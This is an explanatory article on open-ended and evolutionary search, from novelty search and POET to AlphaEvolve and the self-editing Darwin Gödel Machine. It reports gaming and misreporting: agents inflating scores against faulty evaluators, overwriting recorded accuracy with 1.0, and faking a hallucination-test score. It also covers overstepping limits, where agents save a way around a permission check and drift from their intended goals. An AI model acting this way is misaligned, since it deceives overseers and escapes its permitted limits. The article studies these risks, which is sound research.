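# Open-ended and evolutionary search in machine learning, and the risks of systems that exploit or rewrite their own design

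## What open-ended search is and where its flaws can lie

Open-ended search is a family of machine-learning methods that aim to keep producing new and useful things instead of stopping at one best answer. The idea comes from artificial life, a field that builds digital worlds to study how evolution keeps producing new forms. In Tierra, a system from 1991, small programs copied themselves inside a shared computer memory with no goal beyond surviving and replicating. Parasites evolved among them, followed by parasites of those parasites. Machine-learning researchers later took up the idea, partly in the hope of automating their own work, such as designing neural networks (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, 2020).

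Most of these systems rely on evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies a set of candidates, scores them and builds on selected ones. In older systems, programmers wrote the variation step by hand, for example as random bit flips or a rule for splicing two candidates together, according to the University of Virginia's *Module* on coding agents. Now a foundation model (a large pretrained model, such as a language model) often writes the variants. Such a model can rewrite a whole program at once, including, if the designers allow it, the program that runs the search.

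### The loop on a small example

In one packing puzzle, circles that may differ in size must fit inside a square with sides of length 1 without overlapping, and the aim is to make the sum of their radii as large as possible. Answers are easy to check, but good ones are hard to find. The puzzle became a standard exercise after *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reported that the Google DeepMind system of that name had raised the best known sum for 26 circles from 2.6340 to 2.6358.

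Sander (2026), in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*, ran close to the smallest complete version of the loop, using about 400 lines of Python on a home computer. The loop evolves a program that computes packings and scores it by its total over twelve puzzles of 26 to 114 circles.

1. Start. The run begins with a simple seed program that tries many layouts, improves each with a standard optimiser and works out the best radii for it.
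2. Vary. A language model receives the current best program, a table of its results and a list of the last twelve ideas with their outcomes. It writes one complete replacement.
3. Score. The computer runs the new program for up to two minutes per puzzle. A separate checker, which shares no code with the program, recomputes the sums and rejects any overlap or overhang, however tiny.
4. Select. A program with a higher total than the current champion takes its place. The loop discards any other.
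5. Store. The idea and its result go into the history either way.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the money runs out.

The checker in step 3, called the evaluator, is the program, test set or model that scores each candidate. The number it returns is a proxy score because it stands in for what the designers want. The score can match what they want almost exactly for circles, but not for "a good programmer".

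Sander's run lasted fifteen iterations, counting the seed, and cost $27.72. The total rose from 59.39 to 59.98, with the largest increase coming when the language model proposed starting from a hexagonal lattice. All but 0.02 of the rise came in the first $4.96 of spending. Packomania, a public table of best known packings, accepted ten of the results as records. But according to the log, the seed program had already beaten all ten old records before the model proposed anything, and by Sander's own totals the loop contributed less than a quarter of the gain over them.

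Sander keeps a single champion. Larger systems keep an archive, a store of earlier candidates from which the search makes new ones, because the best program so far need not be the best ancestor. For example, *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026) reports that in the 26-circle puzzle, programs that lay the circles out in neat rows with equal radii never get beyond about 0.89 of the record, while programs that use the same rows as a first guess for a numerical optimiser reach about 1.0. The row layout is a stepping stone, a candidate that is not the best so far but leads to a later advance. A candidate's lineage is its chain of ancestors back to the first candidate, and an advance can come from several lineages. In a related puzzle, with 21 circles in a rectangle, *SpecEvo* (2026) reports a winning program whose components all already existed in the population, although no program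 with only one of them had matched its score.

### When a search counts as open-ended

A search for the best packing must eventually stop finding improvements, because the sum of radii has an upper limit. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) gives the most precise account of what would let a search continue indefinitely. By its definition, a system is open-ended, from the perspective of a given observer, if and only if the things it produces are both novel and learnable.

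Both words have a formal meaning here. The system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as programs, game strategies or aircraft designs. An observer who has seen the first t artifacts predicts a later one, artifact T, and ℓ(t, T) is the error of that prediction.

- The sequence is novel if, for every t and every later T, there is some T′ beyond T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. Something harder to predict always lies further ahead of an observer who stopped learning at t.
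- The sequence is learnable if E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t < t′ < T. Having watched for longer always makes the next artifacts easier to predict.

Hughes and colleagues test the definition on a television that shows random static. Once an observer has learned the statistics of the static, nothing new appears, so the system lacks novelty. If someone keeps switching to arbitrary new channels, the novelty never ends, but past channels don't help the observer predict the next one, so the system isn't learnable. Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. A stream of new aircraft designs may be open-ended for a student of aerospace engineering, incomprehensible to a mouse and stale to a superintelligent alien. The length of observation matters too. AdA, an agent that learns tasks in a simulated 3D world, stops surprising people after about a month of training, so Hughes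 and colleagues call it open-ended only for that period.

This definition accounts for usefulness only through what the observer chooses to predict, and it does not account for harm. A system would count as open-ended if it kept finding new ways to fool its evaluator that were understandable in hindsight. Hughes and colleagues want human observers to take precedence for safety, which is sensible but would not exclude such a system, because people can also find an exploit novel and instructive.

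Ecoffet and colleagues contrast open-ended search with directed search, where the experimenter writes the goal as a formula and the algorithm optimizes for it. A search for novelty rewards difference, in the hope of finding something valuable along the way. Evolution is the famous precedent, since it selected only for survival and reproduction yet produced human intelligence. This indirectness also makes such a search hard to control. Most current systems combine the two approaches by scoring candidates against a fixed target but keeping some for their diversity, as the program database of Novikov and colleagues does. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) combines them in the prompt, which gives the model a target sum of radii and also urges it to try fundamentally different approaches when scores level off.

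### Improving the product or improving the searcher

Sander's run improved the packing program, but the language model that wrote it did not change. In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) use this distinction to classify coding agents, which are language models that read code, run tools and repair software. An agent that fixes a program or makes it faster has solved a task. To count as self-evolving, it must change some reusable part of itself, use the changed part in later work, and do that work better. A high score on the task that prompted the change is weak evidence of that improvement, so Zhou and colleagues want the updated agent compared with a frozen copy on held-out tasks, which the search never saw.

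The reusable part is often the harness, the code around a foundation model that controls its tools, memory, search and checks. When a system changes its own code, weights, memory or objective, this is called self-modification. If each improved version makes the next improvement, the process is called recursive self-improvement. The idea goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good speculated that very capable machines could help design still better ones.

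Researchers disagree about when self-improvement counts as "recursive". *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) separates a learner from an improver, meaning the parts that choose experience, build feedback and accept changes, and reserves the word for systems that revise the improver. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines the term by results. Each system must help build a successor that is better at improving things, in that it gets a similar gain for less effort or a bigger gain from the same resources, and this must continue from one successor to the next. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the process can run through a whole research organisation of people, agents and automated evaluators, rather than one program rewriting itself. Partial cases are also common. For example, in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent edit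 its own code but kept fixed the procedure that picks which version to build on.

### Three meanings of a flaw

People who worry that a system will "find flaws in its own design" may mean a fault in the evaluator, a fault in the rest of the system, or a change in the system's goal. In practice, these can occur separately, and they need different remedies.

Circle packing shows how a search exploits a faulty evaluator. *SpecEvo* traces its invalid packings to a simple bug in which a program inflates the radii, or stretches a finished layout to fill the container, and returns the result without rechecking the distances. A sound evaluator rejects such a program, but one that doesn't check for overlaps can give it a high score. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a similarly faulty evaluator in *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving*. Their first version checked neither for overlaps nor for circles outside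 the square, and their system soon reached a proxy score of 35.46, when the best known packing scores about 2.636. The true score was 0. The radii of 26 circles inside the square could not sum to more than 13 even if the circles all lay on top of one another, so these circles must have extended far outside it.

This is reward hacking, which means raising the proxy score without achieving what it stands for. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, rewarded for collecting dirt, that punctures its own bag and collects the same dirt forever. Reward hacking requires no cunning, because variation can produce a candidate that exploits a bug and selection then keeps it. This is a mechanical route to Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Some gaps between the score and the goal are harmless. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) used an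 evaluator that let circles packed in a square overlap by up to a millionth of the square's side, and its best packing became exact once each radius shrank by a hundred-millionth.

A system can also find and fix a fault in its own design. Luo and colleagues' model could edit its evaluator and did so twice, first adding the missing checks and later tightening a tolerance that newer candidates had begun to exploit. The search then matched the AlphaEvolve record. This is encouraging, but it depended largely on how edits were rewarded and accepted. Luo and colleagues rewarded evaluator edits only when the evaluator's scores disagreed with those of an outside evaluator that the model could not edit, and they accepted only edits that reduced the disagreement. They note that without the outside evaluator, a model could raise its reward by weakening its own evaluator.

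A self-editing coding agent can change far more, including its own tools and the script that records its results. If its only editing tool overwrites whole files, it might write a more precise one, which would benefit all its later work. It might also make a mistake and lose the ability to edit files, which would end its lineage. Or it might alter the recording script. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) describes a large and mostly harmless change in which two lines overwrite the measured accuracy with a perfect 1.0 before saving it. This is an example of tampering, which means altering the evaluator, its inputs or its records. In the case of the oversized circles, the evaluator was unchanged, so anyone could run a better check on them. An edit to the records can destroy the evidence, and later versions of the agent may inherit the edit.

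The objective may also change. Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish the experimenter's ideal objective, the explicit incentives that drive the search, and the incentives that the resulting agent in effect acts on. For the coding agent, these might be reliable software written within its permissions, the share of tests passed, and whatever incentives result from its current weights, instructions and memories. The agent could change this last set openly by rewriting its own instructions, but the incentives could also drift. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, imagine two coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. One uses it once and keeps nothing, while the other saves it as a reusable skill, earns a high score with it and applies it in later work. A model trained on that work may pick up the habit. Over many updates,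 finishing the task could come to take priority over staying within permitted limits. Gong and colleagues call this intent drift, but caution that existing studies of shifting behaviour in language models do not by themselves establish drift across updates.

Held-out evaluation catches exploits that depend on particular test cases reasonably well, but it is poor at detecting drift, because an agent can do well on unseen tasks while giving less and less weight to permissions. A changed objective is not necessarily bad. Ecoffet and colleagues note that people use birth control and pursue art and justice, none of which evolution selected for, and that much of what we value comes from that divergence.

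### What each kind of evidence can establish

A theorem proves what follows from its assumptions, so it applies to a real system only as far as those assumptions hold there. Case reports prove that something can happen but not how often, because researchers write up the striking cases. Controlled experiments can isolate a cause, but usually in a small setting that the experimenters built. Audits of recorded runs can measure how often something happens if the auditor, often another language model, can distinguish tampering from legitimate edits. Observation inside AI laboratories covers the most capable systems, but much of it comes from the companies that sell them. Surveys of researchers measure informed opinion, which is useful where other evidence is thin but cannot replace that evidence.

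## How search algorithms build on earlier finds

Sander's circle-packing loop uses hill climbing, keeping only the best program so far and discarding any that score lower. This works as long as each small improvement leads towards the best answer, but the search gets stuck when the path there passes through worse programs. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, compare this to a woven finger trap, which releases your fingers only after you push them further in. Much of the work on open-ended search is about what to keep besides the current best, so that a search can get past such points.

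### Novelty search in a deceptive maze

In Lehman and Stanley's first test, a simulated robot has a fixed time to drive through a maze. A small neural network steers it, using six distance sensors and a crude compass that shows the direction of the goal. Evolution starts with very simple networks and gradually adds nodes and connections. The conventional version of the experiment scores each robot in the obvious way, by how close to the goal it stops.

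In the hard maze, dead ends lead towards the goal. A robot that drives into one stops near the goal and scores well. To reach the goal, its descendants would first have to drive away from it and score worse, and selection removes the ones that do. Researchers call such a problem deceptive because pursuing higher scores leads the search away from a solution.

Novelty search ignores the distance to the goal and rewards robots for stopping somewhere new. For each robot x, the algorithm looks up the k most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier ones, then averages the distances to them:

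ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ is the nearest neighbour, μ₂ the next nearest, and so on. The experimenters decide what counts as a behaviour and how to measure distance. In the maze, a robot's behaviour is the place where it stops, and the distance is the squared straight-line distance between two stopping places.

In a made-up example with k = 3, one robot stops in a crowded dead end, 1, 2 and 2 units from its nearest neighbours. Its novelty is (1 + 4 + 4)/3 = 3. Another stops in an empty corridor, 10, 12 and 14 units from its nearest neighbours. Its novelty is (100 + 144 + 196)/3, or about 147, even if it is further from the goal. Any robot whose novelty is above a set threshold enters the archive, so later robots gain little by stopping in the same place. Once the archive covers the dead ends, only robots that reach unexplored parts of the maze score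 highly, and one of those parts contains the goal. A separate check detects when a robot has reached it.

Lehman and Stanley ran both versions with the same settings and added a control that gave every robot a random score. The table shows how many runs solved each maze.

| Maze | Rewarding novelty | Rewarding closeness to the goal | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
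| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

In the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than assigning scores at random. (The paper gives the result for closeness as 3 in one passage and 4 in a later one, but the difference doesn't affect this conclusion.) Even in the medium maze, novelty search needed only a third as many trials as rewarding closeness did, about 18,000 against 56,000.

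The bottom row shows a limit of novelty search, which works best when the environment restricts what new behaviors are possible. With two outer walls removed, a robot can always stop somewhere new by crossing the empty plain at a slightly different angle, without learning anything about mazes.

Novelty search also depends on how people describe behaviour. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs, because robots in different corridors could have the same description. Recording 200 positions along the route instead of only the last one did no measurable harm. They attributed this to the search reaching complicated networks late, since erratic routes usually need such networks.

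The main result has held up in later maze experiments. In *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), novelty search solved a very hard maze in 85 of 100 runs, while a search for the goal never solved it. But on the "super-hard" map in *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022), novelty search succeeded in only 14 of 50 runs, while a rival method that also does not search for the goal succeeded in 24.

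### A champion for every kind of candidate

Novelty search rewards new behaviour whether or not it performs well. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes MAP-Elites, an algorithm that looks for solutions that are both varied and good. The user chooses a performance measure, such as a robot's speed, and a few features, such as its height and weight. The features form a grid in which each cell covers a small range of heights and weights and holds the fastest robot found so far in that range.

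The algorithm first fills some cells with random designs. It then repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, makes a mutated copy of the design there, measures the copy, and finds the cell where the copy belongs. If that cell is empty, the algorithm stores the copy there. Otherwise, it keeps only the faster of the two designs.

In an example with invented numbers, each cell covers 10 cm of height and 1 kg of weight. The algorithm picks a robot that is 34 cm tall, weighs 2.6 kg and walks at 0.50 metres per second, and makes a copy with a mutation that lengthens its legs. The copy is 47 cm tall, weighs 2.8 kg and walks at 0.31 metres per second, so it belongs in the cell for 40 to 50 cm and 2 to 3 kg. The robot already in that cell walks at 0.27 metres per second, so the copy replaces it. The parent keeps its own cell. A loop that kept only a single champion would have discarded the copy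 because it is slower than its parent. Here the copy stays in the grid, and its descendants may turn out faster than any robot there now.

Mouret and Clune compared MAP-Elites with three other methods on a small vision task, in which a neural network sees eight pixels and must report whether both halves contain a target pattern. The grid sorted networks by connection cost and modularity. Over 20 runs per method, MAP-Elites filled more of the grid than the other methods did, and with better networks. Its best networks also outperformed those from a conventional evolutionary algorithm that selected only for performance. Mouret and Clune presented these experiments as preliminary and planned to redo all of them, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

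Mouret and Clune also traced the champions' ancestry. Most champions had a parent from nearby in the grid, but the lineages of four random champions, traced back to the start, passed through many different regions. Four lineages are a small sample, but they show that a good network of one kind often descends from stepping stones of quite another kind.

The same rule also keeps a design that gets the top score in its cell by exploiting a bug in the speed simulator. Since the algorithm picks parents from all over the grid, that design's descendants can then carry the exploit into other cells.

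### Evolving the problems as well

A solver can learn only a limited amount from a single maze or vision task. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) evolve the problems along with the solvers. The solvers are simulated two-legged walkers, and the problems are obstacle courses with gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground. A walker earns points for moving forward, is penalized slightly for tilting and for motor effort, and loses 100 points if it falls. It solves a course by reaching the end with at least 230 points.

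POET starts with one flat course and one untrained walker. It then cycles through three tasks.

1. It creates courses. Once a walker scores 200, its course can have offspring, which are copies with changes such as taller stumps. POET tries out a walker on each new course and admits the course only if the score falls between 50 and 300, so that it is neither hopeless nor trivial. Unusual courses get priority. At most 20 are active at a time, and the oldest make way for new ones.
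2. It trains each walker on its own course. In each training step POET tries 512 slightly altered copies of the walker's network and shifts the network towards the copies that did well.
3. It attempts transfers. At intervals, walkers from all the other courses try each course, and if one of them beats the resident, it takes over.

The third task mattered a great deal. In each of three runs, POET made about 19,000 attempts to replace a resident, and about half succeeded. In one case, a walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle along in a crouch. POET created a variant of its course with small stumps, where a copy of the walker kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump. It would probably never have learned to stand by training only on flat ground. POET then transferred the upright walker back to the flat course, where it scored 349 after further training. The old crouching walker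 reached only 309 with the same amount of computation.

Wang and colleagues ran POET three more times with transfers switched off to test whether transfer was essential. Those runs covered a smaller range of courses and solved none of the hardest type.

They also tried to train walkers directly on courses that POET had solved. In five attempts per course, the best scores were 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on a rough one and 13.6 on one with high stumps. The walkers had learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle, because standing still avoids the penalty for falling. The search was stuck, as it was at the dead end in the maze. A curriculum that made the ground harder step by step until it matched the target often worked at the easiest of three difficulty levels but failed at the two higher ones.

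These last comparisons favour POET, since the targets came from courses it had already solved, and nobody can choose a particular course for POET in advance. The runs without transfer are a fairer test, because both versions generated their own courses. It is also debatable how open-ended this POET was, since its courses varied in only five ways, each with an upper limit. A follow-up paper, *Enhanced POET* (2020), describes the original as still struggling to balance creativity and optimisation.

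### Language models as the source of variation

Novelty search, MAP-Elites and POET mostly make random changes to numbers. Random changes to the text of a program usually break it. Language models have made such a difference mainly because they can change a program so that it still runs, and their changes often make sense.

FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, searched for mathematical objects by evolving programs that construct them. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with the problem of connecting 50 points with as many links as possible without creating a triangle or a loop of four. An ordinary search adds or removes one link at a time, while FunSearch evolves a short program that draws the whole graph. Calling a language model takes far more computation than changing a link, but the search may need thousands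 or even millions of times fewer candidates. This is because the best graph has a short description as code, while many of the mediocre graphs that would trap an ordinary search may not.

AlphaEvolve extends this approach. Its developers compare the two systems as follows.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it evolves | one Python function, up to 10–20 lines | a whole file in any language, up to hundreds of lines |
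| Samples from the language model | millions | thousands |
| Time to evaluate a candidate | at most 20 minutes on one processor | hours, on many accelerator chips in parallel |
| Language models | small ones, with no gain from larger ones | gains from the strongest available |
| Prompt | earlier solutions only | earlier solutions, background and feedback |
| Scores | one | several at once |

The table lists typical behaviour, not the results of a controlled experiment, so it can't separate the effect of a better loop from that of better models. Both probably contributed to the drop from millions of samples to thousands.

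### Inside AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind has not released AlphaEvolve's code, but published descriptions, including the one in *ThetaEvolve*, agree on the main parts. The program database stores earlier programs with their scores. It keeps some programs because they score well and others because they take a different approach, and it drops the lowest-ranked when it fills up. *ImprovEvolve* (Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2026) identifies the underlying algorithm as MAP-Elites. The database is also split into "islands", separate populations that evolve in parallel so that the descendants of one early success don't fill the whole database.

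To create each new candidate, AlphaEvolve draws a parent program and some other programs from its database. It then builds a prompt containing a description of the problem, any advice from the user, the programs with their scores, and instructions for making edits. One of several language models (originally two versions of Google's Gemini, one fast and one stronger) replies with its reasoning and a set of edits, each giving a passage to find and its replacement. AlphaEvolve applies the edits to the parent. The evaluator runs the new program, checks that its output is valid and returns a score, and AlphaEvolve adds the program to the database.

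For most of the hard mathematical problems, Georgiev and colleagues used what they call search mode, in which each evolved program is itself a search procedure. The program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to find the best object it can, and its score is the score of that object. One slow call to a language model thus starts a search that takes little compute and covers perhaps millions of candidates.

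A new program can also start from the best object found so far and try to improve it. Programs that make large, rough changes tend to do best early in the search, before programs that make small, careful changes overtake them. The final record may come from a chain of specialised programs, none of which could have produced it alone. The disadvantage is that people often can't understand the chain, although they can still study the object it produces.

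Georgiev and colleagues used a generalizer mode to look for patterns and not just record results. In this mode, AlphaEvolve searches for one program that works for every size of a problem. This is harder, but it led to some of their most interesting results. AlphaEvolve found a general construction for the finite field Kakeya problem, which concerns small sets that contain a line in every direction. A second AI system, Deep Think, proved that the construction works, and a third, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a form that a computer can check.

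### Results on 67 problems

Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. It matched the best known result on most of them and beat it on several. Setting up a problem usually took a few hours at most. Google has also used AlphaEvolve in training its own AI models, but the mathematical results are easier for outsiders to check.

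AlphaEvolve fell short of the best known result on other problems, sometimes by a wide margin. Georgiev and colleagues say it does best when the score improves smoothly, so that small gains can guide the search, and that it sometimes struggles otherwise. An archive therefore eases the problem of the deceptive maze without removing it. Georgiev and colleagues also say that experts could probably have matched some of the improvements with conventional methods.

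Later work on packing hexagons supports this. AlphaEvolve fitted 11 regular hexagons with sides of length 1 into a larger hexagon with sides of 3.9301, down from a human record of 3.9434. Kravatskiy and colleagues report that another team then reached 3.9249 with conventional optimisation software and no language model. Their own system, ImprovEvolve, reached 3.9245. Its language model writes only three components, which create a starting layout, improve a layout and perturb a layout. A standard search procedure written by people then uses these components to find a packing.

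Georgiev and colleagues also compared a strong language model with a much cheaper one on a problem about autocorrelation inequalities. The cheaper model needed about twice as many calls but still beat the best published bound for a few dollars. On a harder problem, it never reached the most elaborate constructions. But runs that used only strong models sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in a cheaper one. They attribute this to variety, since the weaker model's ideas are worse on average but different. Experiments with MAP-Elites and POET, which used other methods, also showed that variety helps.

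### Using fewer samples, or training the model

Thousands of samples still take a lot of time and compute when each one needs a language model and a long evaluation. *ShinkaEvolve*, from the company Sakana AI, is designed to reduce both in three places.

It changes how the search chooses parents. One of its methods gives each program a weight w = s · h. The factor s runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the program's score, with the median program at 0.5. The factor h is 1/(1 + N), where N is the number of offspring the program already has. A top program with s = 0.9 and eight offspring has a weight of 0.9/9 = 0.1. A median program with no offspring has a weight of 0.5, so it is five times as likely to become the next parent.

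ShinkaEvolve also filters out near-copies before evaluating them. If a new program is too similar to an existing one by a numerical measure, a language model judges whether the difference is meaningful. The system also tracks which language models have recently produced the biggest improvements over the parent program and uses them more often.

With these changes, it reached about 2.63598 on the 26-circle puzzle after only 150 programs, slightly above AlphaEvolve's 2.63586. But its developers compare that number of programs with what earlier systems typically needed, not with what AlphaEvolve would need running on the same models. The number depends on the language models as well as the algorithm, and their pool included several of the strongest commercial models of the time.

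ShinkaEvolve has also evolved a harness for answering 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, with at most ten calls to a small language model per problem. The winning design used seven calls. Three "experts" solved the problem in different ways, a reviewer criticised each solution, and an editor combined the results. The design also raised scores on the 2023 and 2025 competitions, which were not used in the search. The gain was larger on the 2025 problems than on the 2023 ones, perhaps because many of the 2023 problems were already in the model's training data.

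In AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, the language models never change, and the database and the prompts hold everything learned during the search. *ThetaEvolve* also trains the model during the search, using reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights to make well-rewarded answers more likely. At each step it takes 32 parents from the database and has the model write 16 variants of each, 512 in all. Each variant's score is its reward. Variants that fail to run or break the rules get a small penalty, and so do copies of programs already in the database. Without the penalty for copies, the easiest way to earn a high reward would be to return the current best program unchanged.

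This let a fairly small open model, with 8 billion parameters, slightly beat the ShinkaEvolve record for 26 circles. It needed far more samples, about 33,000 programs over the 65 steps of the main comparison. Training made little difference to that model's final score, which averaged 2.63598 over three runs with training and 2.63595 without it after a longer search. With an even smaller model, training made a large difference. The score was 2.35 with training and 2.10 without it, even though the untrained search ran for three times as many steps.

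*ThetaEvolve*, from late 2025, claims that search with training consistently beats search without it, which is a little too strong. On a matrix problem, the smaller model averaged 0.481 with training and 0.492 in a longer search without it, although its best single run came from training. More importantly, the trained model also did better than the original on problems it had not trained on. The search had made a lasting improvement to the model that generates its variations. Kravatskiy and colleagues mention a 2026 system by Yuksekgonul and colleagues that also relies on reinforcement learning.

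### What people still decide

All of these systems change some things and leave others alone.

| System | What the search changes | What people fix |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty search | the robot's neural network | the maze, what counts as behaviour, the distance measure |
| MAP-Elites | the designs in the grid | the performance measure, the features, the size of the cells |
| POET | the courses and the walkers | the types of obstacle, the points system, the rules for admission and transfer |
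| FunSearch, AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve | a program, or marked parts of it | the evaluator, the task, the first program, the rules of the database |
| ThetaEvolve | a program and the model's weights | the same, plus the training method and penalties |

In every row, people set the criteria for success, and the search is not permitted to change them. ShinkaEvolve uses markers in the code to show which parts can be edited. It rejects any edit that touches text outside the markers and asks the language model to try again. This protects the evaluator from edits, but a program inside the markers can still exploit a weakness in how the evaluator scores it.

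"Fixed" also means fixed during a run. In *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, Bérczi (2026), an outside mathematician, describes running about ten AlphaEvolve experiments on each of three problems. Between runs, he revised the tests and the scoring to close loopholes that the programs had found. As one precaution, he relabeled each test case at random several times and counted only the worst or near-worst result, so that a program couldn't succeed by relying on arbitrary labels.

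People also don't always write the fixed parts themselves. AlphaEvolve's interface uses Gemini models to suggest and write evaluators, and Bérczi used this feature extensively, along with other AI tools for the same purpose. Either way, evaluators can contain errors. *ThetaEvolve* reports several typos in the evaluator that AlphaEvolve's developers supplied for one of the autocorrelation problems, so it scored a different problem from the intended one.

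## Agents that rewrite their own code

AlphaEvolve and its relatives evolve programs that solve a problem, while people write the harness around the language model. But a harness is also a program, so the same kind of search can improve the agent itself. *Goedel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) described an ideal version, which rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. In practice nobody can prove this for an agent that runs on a language model. A new testing tool, for example, might help such an agent with one project and hinder it on the next. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), by Zhang and colleagues, relies on tests instead of proof. It changes the agent, tests the new version on programming tasks, and keeps it as a possible ancestor of later versions.

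### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The search begins with one deliberately simple agent, a language model with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing whole files. Each iteration produces one new agent in five steps.

1. Pick a parent from the archive. The DGM favours agents that score well and have few working offspring, but every agent in the archive keeps some chance.
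2. Find a weakness. A language model reads the log of the parent's attempt at a benchmark task and proposes one general improvement, written like a feature request to a software engineer.
3. Make the change. The parent receives the request as an ordinary programming task, except that the code it has to edit is its own. The edited copy is the new agent.
4. Test the new agent in stages. On SWE-bench, a set of tasks from real Python projects, it first attempts 10 tasks to show that it still works. If it does, it attempts 50 more. If it solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive, it attempts another 140.
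5. Store it. The new agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent. The DGM discards it otherwise.

A successor system uses a similar rule for choosing parents, and *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula. Like ShinkaEvolve's formula, it multiplies a factor based on the agent's score by a factor that shrinks as the agent's number of offspring grows. For an agent that solves a fraction α of the tasks, the score factor is 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − M))), where M is the average score of the three best agents. If M is 0.5, an agent that scores 0.2 still gets about a tenth of the weight of an agent that scores 0.5 and has the same number of offspring.

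People wrote the prompt for step 2, and the DGM cannot change it. It contains the parent's code, log and solution, as well as the benchmark's hidden tests and their results. The model that proposes the improvement can therefore see tests that are hidden from the agent while it works on a task. The instructions are to propose improvements that would help with any project, which discourages tailoring the agent to particular tests but does not rule it out. The scores from the search are therefore closer to training scores than to held-out ones.

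Zhang and colleagues state that the design assumes an agent that gets better at programming will also get better at editing its own code, because that editing is a programming task. If this is right, each improvement helps to make the next one.

### What the Darwin Gödel Machine achieved

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. Zhang and colleagues also ran the DGM on Polyglot, a set of smaller programming exercises in several languages. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that the search used, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, a gain nearly a third smaller. Some drop is normal, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be a lucky one.

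Most of the changes were ones a human engineer might have made. The agents changed their editing tool so that it could show selected lines and replace specific text, which meant they no longer had to rewrite a whole file to fix one line. Later versions tried each task several times and used a language model to choose the best attempt. On SWE-bench, the final agent did about as well as the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had checked, but worse than the best closed systems. On Polyglot, the best agent far surpassed Aider, an open-source agent that people had developed against that benchmark for over a year.

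Zhang and colleagues then removed one part of the system at a time. In one version, the original agent made all the changes, so improved agents never edited the code. Scores rose early in the run and then levelled off. The other version had no archive and always edited the latest agent that still worked, so a bad change made every later improvement harder. The full DGM could branch from an older agent or keep building on one whose score had dropped. On SWE-bench, the best agent's ancestors include two that scored lower than their parents, at iterations 4 and 56, and a search that kept only improvements would have discarded both.

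These comparisons support both parts of the design, but they are hard to repeat because one run on SWE-bench takes about two weeks and costs a lot in language model fees.

The transfer tests are better evidence that the agents had improved in general, since the agents were tested under conditions different from those of the search. Each row of the table compares the starting agent with one the DGM evolved.

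| Evolved on | Tested on | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The agent that evolved on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the agent that evolved on Polyglot, which suggests it had not mainly learned tricks for particular SWE-bench tasks. Transfer in the other direction was much weaker, perhaps because Polyglot tasks mostly involve a single file, so an agent evolving on them has little need to get better at working across several files. The gain also varied with the model. The same evolved harness added 40 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 10 with o3-mini.

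The DGM improved the code around its language models but left the models' weights frozen. It also could not edit the rules for picking parents and admitting agents to the archive. Zhang and colleagues expect the model's ability to limit how far such improvement can go. They suggest that a future version could rewrite its own training script and update the model, but they did not try this. They found no evidence of harmful behaviour in the agents, although a side experiment produced a faked score on a hallucination test. The audit by Wang, Zhang and Shao later found tampering in released runs of self-improving agents.

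### Judging an agent by its descendants

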